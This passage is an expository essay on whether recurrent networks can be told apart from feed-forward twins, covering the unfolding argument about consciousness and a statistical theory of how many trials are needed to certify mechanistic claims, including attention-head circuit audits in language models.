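Machine A unrolls into a row of XOR gates, each combining the previous gate's output with the next input digit. A hundred gates match machine A on every string of up to 100 digits, where a table would need 10<sup>30</sup> entries. The objection that nobody could build the copy therefore doesn't apply here. However, the row has no gate for the 101st digit, while machine A can continue indefinitely. He and colleagues prove a version of this for networks of noisy units. A recurrent network with *n* units has a feed-forward twin with *n*(*T* + 1) units that gives the same outputs with the same probabilities after *T* steps.

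The twin runs the same algorithm as machine A, in the same order, but uses different parts to do it. Flipping machine A's stored bit once, after the fiftieth digit, changes every later output, and flipping the output of the fiftieth gate in the twin's row has the same effect. A permanent fault that makes a gate ignore its input digit affects the two machines differently. Machine A has only one gate, so it ignores the whole string and its output never changes, while the twin ignores only the digit that goes to the faulty gate.

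### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used such twins against two theories of consciousness. Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory both hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, and that a purely feed-forward system is never conscious. The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on people's reports.
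2. For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their insides.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

Suppose surgeons replace the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that responds to incoming spikes with the same outgoing spikes as the original tissue. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person still says that the rain sounds like music. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theories are false if they allow that this person still hears consciously, and that no experiment could support them if they deny it.

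Conversely, a designer can insert a richly recurrent device into a feed-forward network and follow it with layers that undo whatever the device did to the signal. The outputs stay the same, so behaviour can't rule out hidden loops in a system.

Supporters of integrated information theory accept that such twins exist but hold that the feed-forward one is unconscious. Doerig and colleagues call this circular, since only the theory itself gives a reason to believe it.

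Other critics question the second premise. The abstract of a talk, World Wide's *Functional Equivalence*, suggests that the equivalence may hold only for static functions from input to output. This objection is sound if the system has to run indefinitely, as the row of gates shows. But an experiment lasts a limited time, so its whole history of inputs can be treated as one long input. The abstract also uses Block's machine to argue that similar responses in an experiment are not enough to show that two systems have the same mental states.

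*A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2026) argues that recurrent networks whose connection weights change rapidly as they run are not equivalent to their feed-forward twins. Ordinary unrolling would fail for these networks because it copies one fixed set of weights into every layer. A larger twin might still work if it had extra units to calculate each change in the weights and pass the results forwards. Nothing obvious prevents this over a fixed number of steps.

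Feed-forward networks often need many more units than recurrent ones, and the skull limits the size of a brain. Doerig and colleagues agree that recurrence may therefore be a good practical sign of consciousness in humans, but they deny that consciousness consists in recurrence.

The third premise excludes measurements of a system's insides, so the argument is compatible with someone telling the twins apart by opening the implant and seeing at once that it had no loops. The argument is that this discovery wouldn't settle which of the two is conscious, a problem that doesn't arise for someone who only wants to know the mechanism.

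### Two meanings of "functionally equivalent"

Block's table and the sound implant are both functionally equivalent to something, but in different senses. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished systems that match only in their outputs from systems that also share a fine-grained functional organisation. A description of that organisation lists the system's components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the present states of the others. In Chalmers's best-known example, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that each respond to their neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. The final brain is made of different material but has the same organisation down to single neurons.

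Block's table has nothing that corresponds to a person's neurons, so it matches only the outputs. Block also discusses a body run by a crowd of tiny people who imitate the organisation of someone's mind. He treats this as a separate case because it copies more than behaviour. The unrolled network falls between the two. It reproduces every intermediate state of the original, but it has more components, and none of them affects its own later activity.

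Whether the implant is a functionally equivalent copy depends on what counts as a component. The implant preserves the brain's organisation if the whole sound-processing area counts as one component, because it does the same job for neighbouring parts of the brain, but not if each neuron counts as a component.

Doerig and colleagues treat stimulation through implanted electrodes as another input, which a twin could be built to handle. But if the experimenter can set and read every unit, the two senses coincide, because a copy that still matches the original must have the same fine-grained organisation.

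### What a claim about mechanism costs

Many experiments reveal part of a mechanism, giving more access than seeing only the outputs but less than controlling every unit. He and colleagues set out to calculate how much such experiments can establish. Their theory concerns claims such as "this network is recurrent" or "some set of three attention heads carries the answer". An experimenter runs trials and may stop at any point to assert the claim. The stopping rule is a certificate if the probability of a false assertion is at most α, whatever the true mechanism.

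The cost depends on a quantity called the information distance, *D*\*. To find it, consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and ask how much evidence an average trial provides against each of them. *D*\* is the amount for the rival that is hardest to rule out, assuming that the experimenter divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way. Any certificate that is sure to be issued eventually needs, on average, at least

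$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. The logarithm is natural, and the unit of evidence is the nat. One nat multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by *e*, about 2.7.

Suppose there is only one possible experiment. The true mechanism switches a certain unit on in 80 per cent of trials, and the hardest rival would do so in 50 per cent. Then

$$D^* = 0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

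For an error rate of 5 per cent, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3.0, so the experimenter needs about 16 trials on average. If the rival also predicted 80 per cent, *D*\* would be zero, and He and colleagues prove that no certificate would then assert the claim with a probability above α, however long the experiment lasted. They also prove that a suitable method comes close to the minimum average number of trials as α becomes very small, even if the experimenter starts with no knowledge of the mechanism.

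### A pair that agrees on the output

He and colleagues built a pair of networks for which *D*\* is exactly zero. The recurrent one has four units, each of which computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The units are correct 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent reliability. In both networks, the input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

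In the recurrent network, the output depends on the other three units at the first step, and each of those depended on three units at the start. Unit 1's starting state enters this calculation three times and every other starting state enters it twice. Even counts cancel, so the output is simply the input, disturbed by noise. If a unit is right with probability *p*, its fidelity is 2*p* − 1, and fidelities multiply:

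$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.155, \qquad 0.394 \times 0.394 = 0.155$$

The left product is for the recurrent network's four units, and the right is for the chain's two links. Each network's output therefore equals its input 57.8 per cent of the time, from any starting state.

The experimenter wants to certify that the first network is integrated, meaning that cutting any part off from the rest would destroy some of its causal influence. No feed-forward chain has this property. An experimenter who can only set the input and read the output at this delay cannot certify the claim with any number of trials, but looking inside the network would help.

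| What the experimenter records | Trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 | Evidence per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | never | 0 |
| One inner unit | about 17 | 0.18 nats |
| All four units | about 4 | 0.75 nats |

The last column is log 20 divided by the number of trials. For one inner unit, that is 3.0/17, or about 0.18 nats, so an average trial multiplies the odds by about 1.2. These figures allow for a sensor that gives wrong readings in 10 per cent of trials.

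Most of the evidence from the inner unit comes from trials in which units 3 and 4 start in different states. In these trials, unit 2 of the recurrent network tends to take the opposite state to the input, while unit 2 of the chain tends to copy the input.

Choosing between two known machines takes seventeen trials, but ruling out a whole family of rivals takes many more. He and colleagues also certified that another four-unit network was integrated above a set level, with every network that had the same wiring but different reliabilities as a possible rival. That took a median of 39,000 trials, with all four units recorded.

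The match also holds for only one delay. If the experimenter compares unit 1 of the recurrent network with unit 2 of the chain after a single step, some probabilities differ by as much as 0.48. A different feed-forward network matches the recurrent one at that delay.

### Units that nobody records

Recording most of a network may still leave its mechanism undetermined. Suppose an experimenter sets the starting state of a four-unit network and records three of the units one step later. The fourth unit's reliability affects only its own next state, which the experimenter doesn't record, so it has no effect on the data. In one such network, the recordings were compatible with any degree of integration from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. More trials would not narrow this range, but recording after a second step can, because by then the fourth unit has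 influenced the others.

He and colleagues studied a network of five units, two of them hidden, in which each unit reads all the others. The three recorded units respond only to whether the two hidden ones agree, and an error in either hidden unit has the same effect on that agreement. Recordings that start from a known state, however long, therefore reveal the product of the hidden units' fidelities but not the separate values. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same data as 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32. This ambiguity is a symmetry, as with the two crab conductances.

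One intervention can distinguish the two cases. The experimenter forces the first hidden unit into a chosen state after the first step and reads the recorded units after the second. The forced unit can't be wrong, so any remaining error comes from the second hidden unit, whose fidelity is 0.80 in one case and 0.64 in the other. This changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1.8 percentage points, so the experimenter would need many trials to detect the difference, but without the intervention no number of trials would be enough.

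### One working circuit, or no smaller one

He and colleagues applied the same theory to the swap tests that had shown that equally accurate networks can have circuits of different sizes. They wanted to certify that swapping some set of at most *k* attention heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of interventions needed depends on how far the best set's success rate is above 90 per cent, and it roughly quadruples when that gap halves. In one GPT-2 model, swapping the best pair of heads succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, and certifying that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions. In GPT-2 small, swapping the best three heads succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time, and certifying that three are enough took 93,916.

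Researchers normally run a batch of prompts and report the success rate. When He and colleagues tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point, batches of 100 prompts supported the false claim 38 per cent of the time, and batches of 2,000 still did so 16 per cent of the time.

They then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the name that isn't repeated, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they used a search to find candidate sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate how well those sets worked. They registered their claims, and how many interventions they expected each to need, before running the real trials on newly drawn prompts. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of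 the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which they had expected to happen 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers registered only claims that the pilot study had already suggested were true, so the high success rate is less surprising than it looks. The accurate predictions of cost are more impressive. Every certificate also covers only prompts of the kind tested, so a set of heads that carries the answer in these sentences might not do so in others.

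Proving that no smaller set would do is a different task. These are the costs for the three-billion-parameter model on naming capitals.

| Claim | Sets to test | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of three heads is enough | one that works | 100 |
| No single head is enough | 576 | 1,152 |
| No pair of heads is enough | 165,600 | 331,456 |

The researchers can show that a small circuit is enough by finding one example. If the search finds one early, the number of other sets doesn't matter. But to show that no smaller circuit is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set, so the work grows with the number of those sets.

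Most pairs of heads that fail can be ruled out with about two interventions, because a pair that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time would have at most a 1 per cent chance of failing twice in a row. But the number of sets grows quickly with their size. This model has 31.7 million sets of three heads, and ruling them all out at two interventions each would take more than 60 million interventions. He and colleagues tested no sets larger than pairs this way, and for ten of the 16 combinations of model and task they could give only a range for the size of the circuit.
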